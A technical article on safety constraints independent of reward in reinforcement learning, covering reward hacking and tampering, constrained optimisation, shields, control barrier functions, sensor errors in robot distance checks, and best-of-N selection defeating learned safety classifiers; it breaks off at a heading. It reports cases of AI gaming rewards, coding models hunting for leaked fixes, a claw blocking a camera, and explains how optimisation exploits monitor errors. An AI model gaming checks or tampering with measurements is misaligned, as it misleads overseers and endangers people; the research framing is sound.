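# Safety constraints that do not depend on reward signals, and the weak points in their measurements

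## Rewards, constraints and the measurements between them

A reward-independent constraint is a limit on an artificial agent's behaviour that does not depend on the reward the agent earns. Engineers add such limits because agents often find ways to earn reward that their designers did not want. For example, a speed limit for a robot working near people applies even if the robot would finish sooner by moving faster. Enforcing the limit still requires facts, such as the distance to the nearest person, and those facts come from sensors and software that can be wrong.

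### Reward hacking

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the *agent* improves by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is its *environment*. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the agent takes an *action* at each step, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an *observation*, such as a camera image. The *state* is the actual condition of the environment at that moment, and an observation may show only part of it. The agent's *policy* maps what has happened so far to a probability for each possible next action. The agent also receives a *reward*, a single number, at every step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later ones counting for less. Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return.

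The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the designers care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the stand-in the proxy and the intended measure the true reward. They define a proxy as hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

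*Reward hacking* means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2016 case in which an agent learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the in-game score as its reward. The score also counts targets hit along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon and repeatedly hit three targets that kept reappearing, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players. Current systems behave similarly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard problems they had not seen before, counted a passing test suite as success, and made sure the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, for instance by searching the project's history for the later fix.

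The boat and the coding models exploited reward functions that assigned a high value to behaviour that did not deserve it, which Leike and colleagues call *reward gaming*. Neither interfered with the process that computes the reward, which would have been *reward tampering*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that this process is always physically implemented. Even the score of a board game is held in a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with enough access could alter.

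Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, further divide tampering into two kinds. An agent may change the reward function, such as by rewriting its source code, or corrupt the information that reaches the function. As an example of the second kind, Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so shuts off its vision. A more accurate reward function helps against gaming, whereas tampering calls for protecting the hardware and software around that function.

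The border between gaming and tampering is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues also describe a robot claw that was being trained to grasp objects. People judged its progress on video from a single camera, and the claw learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp on the video. One could call this gaming an unreliable judge, or tampering with what the judge could see. Skalse and colleagues find the distinction "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering wherever the state records its effects. They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, whereas Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" only for influence on the reward process, which excludes gaming.

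Better rewards alone will probably not solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including policies that choose at random, then every proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) interprets this result as leaving two options, restricting the possible policies or controlling how hard the agent optimises. A constraint restricts the policies, but not every restriction is enough. For example, keeping only the policies that score well on the proxy leaves hacking possible. A constraint also covers only the harm it describes. A rule against collisions would have stopped the boat from ramming its rivals but not from circling the lagoon.

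### Limits on average and limits at every step

The standard formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which attaches a second number, the *cost*, to each step. Reward measures how well the task is going and cost measures safety, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem, in the form that Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give in the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is

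$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is a limit that the designer picks. If there are several kinds of danger, each has its own cost and its own limit.

The weakness of a limit on expected damage is that it applies to an average over many runs, so single runs can go far beyond it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Once it goes right, it earns no more reward and does no more damage. If no run may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies do 5 units of damage on average, but under the second, one run in six does no damage and about 13 in a hundred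 do more than 10 units.

Designers also tend to set $d$ above zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that this permits some positive average cost, which is incompatible with a rule that must never be broken. Limiting an average is sensible for wear on a gearbox, but it is a poor way to limit collisions with people.

A *hard constraint* applies at every step. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the cost of each move from state $s_t$ by action $a_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ must satisfy

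$$C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Their example is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Careful releases cannot make up for a careless one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an intermediate version, in which policies must stay inside a set of safe states for a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. With a suitable choice of cost, an ordinary limit on expected cost can imply this constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

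Strict rules are harder to guarantee, especially while the agent is still learning. Some methods in the survey by Zhao and colleagues comply only once training has converged, and the policy may break the rule before then. Others aim to comply throughout training, but they either need much prior knowledge about how the environment behaves or explore slowly outwards from a policy already known to be safe.

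### From the world to the brakes

Every formula above treats the state as known, but a working safety check has to infer it, and the inference can go wrong at several stages.

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 describes a mode of operation in which an industrial robot arm that shares its workspace with people must stay far enough from any person to stop before it touches them. The 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard absorbed that specification, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Bricher and Müller (2025) compared deep-learning methods for locating people near a robot. They built an experimental version of this mode in which the arm slows down instead of stopping, and they measured its parts separately.

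The chain starts in the world, with a worker near the arm. A depth camera produces the *sensor reading*, a colour image with distances. A neural network finds the person in the image, and further software turns the result into a *state estimate*, which is what the system infers about the world from its readings. Here, it is the position of the nearest part of the worker's body. The arm's position comes from its joint angles. The *rule* compares the estimated gap between the worker and the arm with the required minimum, and the result is the *verdict*. The last link is *enforcement*, in which a separate safety controller passes the new speed limit to the robot.

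The required minimum is itself a sum:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ allows for the person's movement while the system reacts, $S_r$ for the delay in reading the robot's position, and $S_s$ for the distance the robot needs to stop. In this formula $C$ is how far a hand or arm can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it, not a cost. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the estimated positions of the person and the robot. At gaps above half a metre, the calculation uses a human speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a system that takes half a second to react must allow 0.8 metres for human movement alone.

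Bricher and Müller checked the camera's estimates against a motion-capture system. Within 4 metres of the camera, their best method located body parts to within about 15 centimetres in depth. At 6 metres the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre, and in certain poses one method failed to detect the person. These figures come from one volunteer and from equipment that is not certified for safety use, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a commercial system would be, although they do show where the errors arise.

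Suppose the rule requires a distance of 1.5 metres, which includes an allowance, $Z_d$, of 15 centimetres for errors in locating the worker. The worker is 1.3 metres away, but the system estimates 1.6. The arm keeps its full speed, even though the rule is sound and the controller applies it correctly. This is a *false acceptance*, an unsafe action that the check passes as safe. $Z_d$ prevents it only when the error is no larger than the designer expected. If the camera misses the worker altogether, there is no distance to compare with the minimum, and the arm's response depends on whether the software treats a missing detection as an empty room or as a fault.

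### Three kinds of independence

The distance formula contains no term for reward, so the required gap stays the same even if the robot loses time on every cycle. This property is *independence of computation*, and it is all that "reward-independent constraint" means. Safety filters, which pass, block or replace each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, usually have it. Two stronger properties are easy to confuse with it.

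One is *independence of training*: nobody uses the verdict to train or select the agent. Many constraints lack this. Zhao and colleagues describe a common method that subtracts the cost from the reward, which for a single constraint gives

$$R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \lambda \,\bigl(C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - w\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The calculation of $C$ still ignores reward. But the agent now learns from the combined number, so anything that lowers the measured cost pays off, including behaviour that lowers only the measurement. The penalty has another drawback, which Leike and colleagues note: a larger reward later on can make up for it, so blocking an action can work better than punishing it.

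Keeping the cost in a separate constraint also doesn't help much if training still searches for policies whose measured cost stays below $d$, because the agent can then learn to exploit the check's mistakes. The kind of mistake matters as well as the error rate. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that checks with purely random errors held up better in training than realistic checks of similar accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to learn. Selection can exploit mistakes even without training. If a program generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one that a learned safety check accepts, it may keep an answer that the check was wrong to accept. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls this failure safety hacking.

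The other property is *independence of inputs*, meaning that the agent can influence the measurements only by changing the thing they measure. A robot arm should be able to change the sensor reading by backing away from a worker, but not by blocking the camera's view of the worker, which leaves the danger unchanged. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) mounted their laser scanner beside the workspace, out of the robot's reach. However, they took the arm's position from the robot's own controller, so one of the two positions in their distance calculation came from the machine they were trying to constrain.

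Everitt and colleagues offer a test for when such access becomes a problem. An instrumental goal is one that serves only as a means to reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. An agent that can affect a sensor, and could earn more if the check let it through, meets both conditions for *measurement tampering*, which means changing what the sensors report instead of bringing about what they are meant to measure. A diagram of causes and effects can rule out this incentive if no path leads from the agent's actions through the sensor to its reward. A path does not prove that the incentive is real, though, and a weak agent may never find it.

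In both of these robot studies the arm followed a fixed programme and did not learn from being slowed down, so the errors that Bricher and Müller measured arose without any training pressure to produce them. The same distance rule would be tested more severely on an arm that learns by trial and error, with the rule as a penalty in its reward and the camera on its own wrist. The rule's formula would still contain no term for reward. But the arm would avoid a penalty in every posture where the camera lost sight of the worker and the software took the missing detection for an empty room, so training would favour those postures even though no one intended it.

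## Filters that block unsafe actions without consulting the reward

A safety filter must look more than one step ahead, because an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. The filter therefore needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and it must keep the agent out of every state from which no later action could prevent an accident. Two common types of filter are the *shield*, which suits environments with a finite number of states, and the *control barrier function*, which suits continuous ones, such as that of a moving vehicle.

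### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the shield using the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, but the designers do not know how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designers do know that between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

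The designers compute the shield before the agent starts to learn. They combine the rules and the rough model of the water into a game with 602 states, in which the agent chooses valve settings and an imaginary opponent chooses the flows within the limits of the model. An algorithm then searches backwards from the unsafe states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the search. It marks every state from which the opponent can force the system into an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. It goes on to mark every state from which the opponent can force the system into a marked one, and it stops when it finds no more. The unmarked states form the *winning region*, $W$. In state $s$ the shield permits the actions

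$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state lies in } W\}.$$

For the tank, this means the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, it has to stay open for three seconds, during which as much as 6 litres could flow in while none flows out. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is still safe, but from 94 it could reach the limit of 100. This calculation does not use the agent's energy savings.

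A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any forbidden choice. If the shield replaces choices, the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Sometimes no action is safe against everything the environment might do, as with a drone in gusty wind. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that permit an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The weakness is that the agent may keep taking risks. In one of their examples, a risky action fails with probability 0.1, and the limit over four steps is also 0.1. The shield permits the risky action every time because the agent could still avoid all further risk. An agent that takes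 it four times in a row fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 percent. A reward that favours the risky action would encourage this, so the overall risk under such a shield depends on the reward even though the shield does not use it.

### Control barrier functions

For a continuous system, the designer describes safety with a function $h$ of the state $x$. The safe set consists of all states with $h(x) \ge 0$, and $h$ is zero at its boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form

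$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f(x)$ is how the state drifts without intervention, and $g(x)$ determines the effect of the action $u$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ on the right is strictly increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$. This means $h$ can fall quickly well inside the safe set, must fall more slowly as the state nears the boundary, and cannot fall at the boundary.

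Suppose the agent proposes the action $k(x)$. The filter then looks for the nearest action that meets the condition:

$$\min_{u} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - k(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step. If the proposed action already meets the condition, it passes unchanged.

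One application that Ames and colleagues discuss is a car that must keep a minimum time gap $\tau$ to the vehicle ahead. They use $h = D - \tau v$, where $D$ is the distance between the vehicles and $v$ is the car's speed. Suppose the required gap is 2 seconds, $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, and the car drives at 20 metres per second, 44 metres behind a vehicle that holds a steady 15 metres per second. Then $h = 44 - 40 = 4$. The distance shrinks by 5 metres per second, and an acceleration of $u$ changes $\tau v$ by $2u$ per second, so the condition becomes $-5 - 2u \ge -2$, or $u \le -1.5$. The filter therefore replaces a command to speed up with braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, but leaves a command to brake harder than that unchanged.

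### Why the guarantee covers every reward

If the system starts inside the safe set, any action the filter lets through keeps it there for the next step, and the same reasoning then applies from the new state. This holds however the agent came to propose its actions, so *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for any sequence of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces during training. A badly chosen reward changes only what the agent proposes. The same is true of a reward that the agent has tampered with, as long as the tampering does not also affect the filter's inputs.

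The argument for control barrier functions uses continuous time. Since $h$ is not allowed to fall when it is zero, it cannot become negative. The proof by Ames and colleagues also requires the executed action to vary continuously with the state.

The proofs assume that the filter has the exact state. In the car example, if a sensor measured the distance as 50 metres instead of 44, $h$ would be 10 and the condition would become $u \le 0$, so the filter would let the car hold its speed when it should be braking. The filter also needs the speed of the vehicle ahead, which does not appear in $h$ but affects how fast $h$ changes. A later section covers filters built for uncertain state estimates.

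The model must also be correct, meaning that it includes everything the environment can do. It may be coarse, like the model of the tank, as long as it errs by including too much. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if the model wrongly treats a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will not prevent the agent from entering it. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. This is reasonable in a proof, which covers only environments that fit the model, but it is a weakness in a real plant, where an observation that contradicts the model would be a good reason to stop.

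The remaining assumptions are that the system starts in a safe state and that a safe action is always available. The second often fails in practice.

### States with no permitted action

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield always has at least one action to allow inside its winning region. But the winning region may be empty or may leave out the starting state. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists in that case and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible. An event outside the model can also push the system out of the winning region. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback in advance, such as braking, landing, or taking the action that carries the least risk.

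Control barrier functions have this problem more often, because it is easy to write down a plausible $h$ without checking that some action always satisfies the condition. Suppose the car from the example is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Then $h = 0$, and the condition requires braking at 10 metres per second squared. If the brakes can manage only 8, the quadratic program has no solution. The car can't keep the two-second gap, but it could still stop within 25 metres and avoid a crash. If the filter only reported an error and left the agent's last command in force, the car could hit the vehicle.

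Under current methods, the program can still have no solution. The safety theorem in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) assumes that a solution exists in every state, and the paper names limits on the available action as one reason it might not. Retuning the constraint does not always help. In a simulation in *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), doubling one of the constraint's parameters restored a solution only for a while, and even full braking from the outset could not keep the system in the required region from the same initial state. Constraints that are each satisfiable alone can also conflict, as when a car must keep its distance from both the vehicle ahead and the one behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that testing barriers one at a time does not establish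 that they are compatible.

A common workaround is to add a *slack variable*, which in effect replaces the hard constraint with a penalty for violating it. The program then always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the solution is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

Ames and colleagues describe a better remedy, which is to shrink the safe set. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a measure of the safety margin, such as the distance to the obstacle. For each state $x$, $h(x)$ is the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre started immediately. Under mild technical conditions, the filter permits the manoeuvre everywhere in the new safe set. However, the filter intervenes earlier and may rule out states that a better manoeuvre could have handled. $h$ is also hard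 to compute when the state has many dimensions.

### A proved filter with a camera in front of it

Early filters for reinforcement learning mostly read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so they did not have to estimate the state. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt and colleagues (2020) used images instead.

Their filter had two parts. A neural network, the object detector, found the safety-relevant objects in each image and estimated their positions. A monitor then used those positions to classify the proposed action as safe or unsafe. The researchers derived the monitor from a mathematical model of the motion and proved the model safe with a computer theorem prover, KeYmaera X. If the monitor rejected an action, the system picked one of the safe actions at random. The agent learned from the whole image, so its reward could depend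 on objects that the detector did not recognize.

They tested the method in four simple simulated environments. In the first, the agent collected X marks and avoided O marks. In the second, it followed another vehicle at a fixed distance, and in the third, it steered around obstacles to a goal. They built the fourth to invite reward hacking. The agent earned reward for picking up "messes" and was supposed to avoid obstacles, but any obstacle it hit was replaced by a random number of new messes. The agent could therefore earn extra reward by hitting obstacles and picking up the messes that appeared.

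The comparison was with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, run with and without the filter. The violations are those during training.

| Environment | Reward without filter | Reward with filter | Violations without filter | Violations with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and O marks | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Vehicle following | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
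| Messes and obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The filter prevented every violation and barely reduced the reward. In the vehicle-following task, it nearly doubled the reward. The fourth environment provides limited evidence about reward hacking because both agents struggled to learn the task. The unfiltered agent hit obstacles thousands of times but ended with slightly less reward than the filtered one. The filter blocked collisions, but it wasn't tested against an agent that had learned to gain reward from them. The hack was also easy to block because it required a collision, which the rules already prohibited.

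The safety proof assumes that every position the detector estimates lies within a known distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. The monitor allows for an error of that size by requiring a larger gap. The proof does not show that the detector is this accurate, but it was plausible in these environments, where objects had a constant size and appearance and the researchers could generate training images by pasting a picture of each object onto a background. No choice of $\epsilon$ covers an object that the detector misses entirely. Hunt and colleagues also left out a second monitor, used in earlier work by Fulton and Platzer, that checked during operation whether the environment still behaved as the model predicted.

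Later researchers relaxed the need for a hand-written model of the environment. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a model learned from experience, along with learned estimates of future danger that extend how far ahead the shield can check. The shield is therefore only as reliable as the learned model and estimates.

Oh and colleagues measured how such approximation can affect safety. They trained two filters for a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities, far beyond the six or so dimensions at which computing the safe set exactly becomes impractical. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the current state was safe. It reduced violations compared with two unfiltered learning methods but did not eliminate them. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by a series of fallback actions, and accepted the proposal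 only if the car could reach a known safe state such as a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second filter's fallback was also a neural network, but the filter checked the fallback's result in simulation each time instead of relying on a prediction, so its reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Reward hacking within the permitted set

Oh and colleagues also proved that a filter need not reduce performance if it is perfect, meaning that it intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. With such a filter, if the learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the filtered environment, the agent earns the highest return of any safe policy. Hunt and colleagues had proved a similar result for their filter.

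This guarantee helps only if the reward is right. If the highest-scoring safe policy is a hack, like the boat's circling in the lagoon, the same theorem implies that the agent will converge to it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the general point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint, including a shield, and still hack its reward. Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit a bug or a gap in the environment's rules, although the two kinds overlap. Added constraints can close the gaps, but a flawed reward generally needs revising.

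How much hacking a filter leaves possible is partly a mathematical question. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues from the previous section shows that two rewards are hackable over the set of all policies unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each combination of state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that combination. We can therefore treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward as a direction in which the return increases. The policies fill a solid region, so from any point inside it we can move a little in every direction. If the two rewards point in different directions, some small move increases one return and decreases the other.

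The theorem of Skalse and colleagues can be extended to an agent with a filter by treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do in their proof. This step is needed because the theorem requires a set of policies with some volume, and a filter leaves the set with no volume by fixing the probability of every forbidden action at zero. In the new environment, the agent may propose any action, and a forbidden proposal has the effect and the reward of the action that replaces it. Every policy is therefore available, and the theorem holds if the environment has finitely many states and actions, as Skalse and colleagues assume. The two rewards remain hackable unless they rank all *permitted* policies identically or one of them gives all permitted policies the same value.

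A filter can completely remove the possibility of reward hacking only in special cases. The most useful is when the reward and the designer's intention disagree only about behaviour that the filter forbids. If crashing into obstacles were the only behaviour that the reward misvalued in Hunt and colleagues' fourth environment, their filter would have been enough to prevent reward hacking.

Even small differences between the reward and the true value of permitted behaviour leave the reward hackable. Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of four routes each day, and the filter blocks the route through a crowd. The other three are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the owner, but the robot's rewards for them are 3, 1 and 0. The routes rank in the same order on both measures. If the robot switches from always taking the middle route to tossing a coin between the best and worst permitted routes, its average reward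 rises from 1 to 1.5, but the average value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.5.

The example also shows how strict the definition is. A robot that maximised its reward would take the best route every day, which is what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. The theorem is best read as ruling out a general assurance, so after filtering, the designer still has to check whether the reward leads to good behaviour among the remaining actions.

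If the robot had to commit to a single route, its reward would be unhackable, because only three policies would remain and both rewards rank them the same way. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem, because the result fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true reward, reverse its ranking or treat both policies as equal.

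The result for finite sets is hard to use in practice because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is one. Learning agents also usually keep some randomness to explore, and Skalse and colleagues proved that the negative theorem still applies to policies that are almost deterministic.

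## How selecting for high reward finds the errors in a learned safety check

The filters in the previous section enforce rules that a designer can write down, such as a minimum distance. Nobody has a formula for whether a language model's answer would help its reader hurt someone, so developers train a second model to judge safety from examples. This model wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. It does not use the reward, but choosing the accepted answer with the highest reward can produce an unsafe answer far more often than choosing one at random would.

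*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, by Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, analyses a common procedure of this kind. A language model writes $N$ independent answers to the same prompt. A learned safety model scores each answer, and the system discards those below a threshold. A *reward model*, which estimates how good an answer is, then scores the rest, and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. If none remain, it returns nothing. A larger $N$ takes more computation but is more likely to produce a very good answer.

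The procedure fails in two stages. The first is *contamination*, where some of the survivors are false acceptances. This depends on the safety model and on what the language model tends to write. The second is *amplification*, where the reward model scores these false acceptances higher than the safe survivors. Amplification can grow with $N$ even if the share of false acceptances among the survivors stays the same.

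### One false acceptance in a hundred candidates

In a simulated example by Wachi and colleagues, 39 percent of candidates are safe and pass the check, 60 percent fail it, and 1 percent are unsafe but pass. Unsafe candidates therefore make up 2.5 percent of those that pass. Among the candidates that pass, safe ones have a value of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model estimates these values with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. It therefore greatly overrates some unsafe candidates and greatly underrates others.

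With $N=1$ there is nothing to rank, and 2.3 percent of the returned answers were unsafe, close to the share among survivors. At $N=8192$ the unsafe share rose to 99.96 percent, and the average true value of the returned answer fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Picking a survivor at random kept the unsafe share near its starting level at every $N$.

A rough calculation shows why. Out of 8,192 candidates, about 3,195 safe ones and 82 unsafe ones survive. The best safe candidate typically scores about 1.5, because an error of 3.5 standard deviations adds only 0.7. An unsafe candidate needs an error of only 1.3 standard deviations to reach the same score, which happens about one time in ten, so at least one of the 82 almost certainly reaches it.

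The researchers also changed one feature of the example at a time. When the errors had the same spread for both groups, the failure rate fell to zero by $N=32$, so a large number of candidates is not harmful in itself. With a spread of 0.6 for the unsafe group, the failure rate at $N=8192$ was 69.7 percent. Without any false acceptances, the failure rate was always zero. The outcome therefore depends on an assumption about the reward model's errors, and only experiments can show whether that assumption holds for real reward models.

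### When failure becomes certain

For a score $t$, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the check and scores above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at least

$$\bigl(1-\Psi_A(t)\bigr)^N - \bigl(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\bigr)^N$$

and at most

$$1-\bigl(1-\Psi_B(t)\bigr)^N + \bigl(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\bigr)^N.$$

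Both bounds hold for every $t$. The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe survivor scores above $t$ and no safe one does, in which case the system must return an unsafe answer. The upper bound comes from the opposite case, in which at least one safe survivor scores above $t$ and no unsafe one does. In the simulated example with $N=8192$, setting $t=1.75$ gives a lower bound of about 0.99.

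We expect $N\Psi_A(t)$ safe survivors and $N\Psi_B(t)$ unsafe ones above $t$. If the threshold can rise with $N$ so that the first number shrinks to zero while the second grows without limit, the probability of failure approaches 1. Roughly, this requires the unsafe survivors to have the heavier upper *tail*, meaning that they are relatively more common among extremely high scores. If the errors are normally distributed, a larger spread for the unsafe group is enough. A higher true value for safe answers does not help in the long run, because that advantage is fixed while the best scores keep rising with $N$.

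Good average accuracy does not rule this out. The researchers construct a case with only two possible answers. The model writes the unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$, the check accepts it, and the reward model overrates it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the average errors of the check and the reward model shrink towards zero. But the system still returns the unsafe answer whenever it is among the $N$ candidates, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, about 3,000 candidates make failure 95 percent likely.

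Conversely, a reward model can score every answer wrongly and do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Similar results hold without a safety check. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports simulations in which each candidate's score was its true value plus an independent error, and the system kept the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true value kept improving as the number of candidates grew. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, selection barely improved the true value, because the winner was the candidate with the largest error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a third possibility, where further optimisation lowers the true value.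 A safety check adds a complication, because whether the answer is safe depends on how the tails differ between the safe and unsafe candidates that pass the check.

### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested the procedure on 714 adversarial prompts from three public collections. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each. The safety check was Llama Guard 3, a learned classifier, which accepted an answer if it gave at least a 0.95 probability that the answer was safe. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted answers. To judge which of these were unsafe, the researchers used another classifier, from the HarmBench test set. They do not treat its labels as ground truth, and some of the recorded failures may be its mistakes.

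They then replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork, and in a further test they replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma. At $N=256$ they also separated failures in which every survivor was unsafe from those in which an unsafe survivor outscored a safe one.

| Check and reward model | Failures at N = 1 | Failures at N = 256 | Only unsafe survivors | Unsafe outscored safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
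| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns add up to the total at $N=256$, apart from rounding. With Beaver, increasing the number of candidates left fewer prompts with only unsafe survivors, but unsafe answers ranked first often enough to raise the total. Beaver's own scores improved as $N$ grew, but the returned answers got lower scores from another language model, which gave no credit to unsafe or useless answers.

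With Skywork the trend reversed. The candidates, the check's verdicts and the safety labels were the same as with Beaver, so the difference must come from how the two reward models ranked the same answers. A developer therefore cannot predict the failure rate from the check's error rate alone, and a check that works well with one reward model may not be adequate with another. Skywork's good result also covers only 256 candidates, and the ordering of the tails could change with more.

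The increases are modest compared with the simulated example. The ShieldGemma test is the weaker evidence because its rise was 2.7 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Small and large $N$ are also hard to compare because the percentages count only cases in which at least one answer passed the check. With ShieldGemma, the cases in which no answer passed fell from 14.2 to 1.3 percent, so the mix of prompts changed too. A fairer baseline is to pick a passing answer at random at the same $N$. The failure rate with Llama Guard and Beaver exceeded this baseline by more as $N$ grew.

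### Limiting how far selection can go

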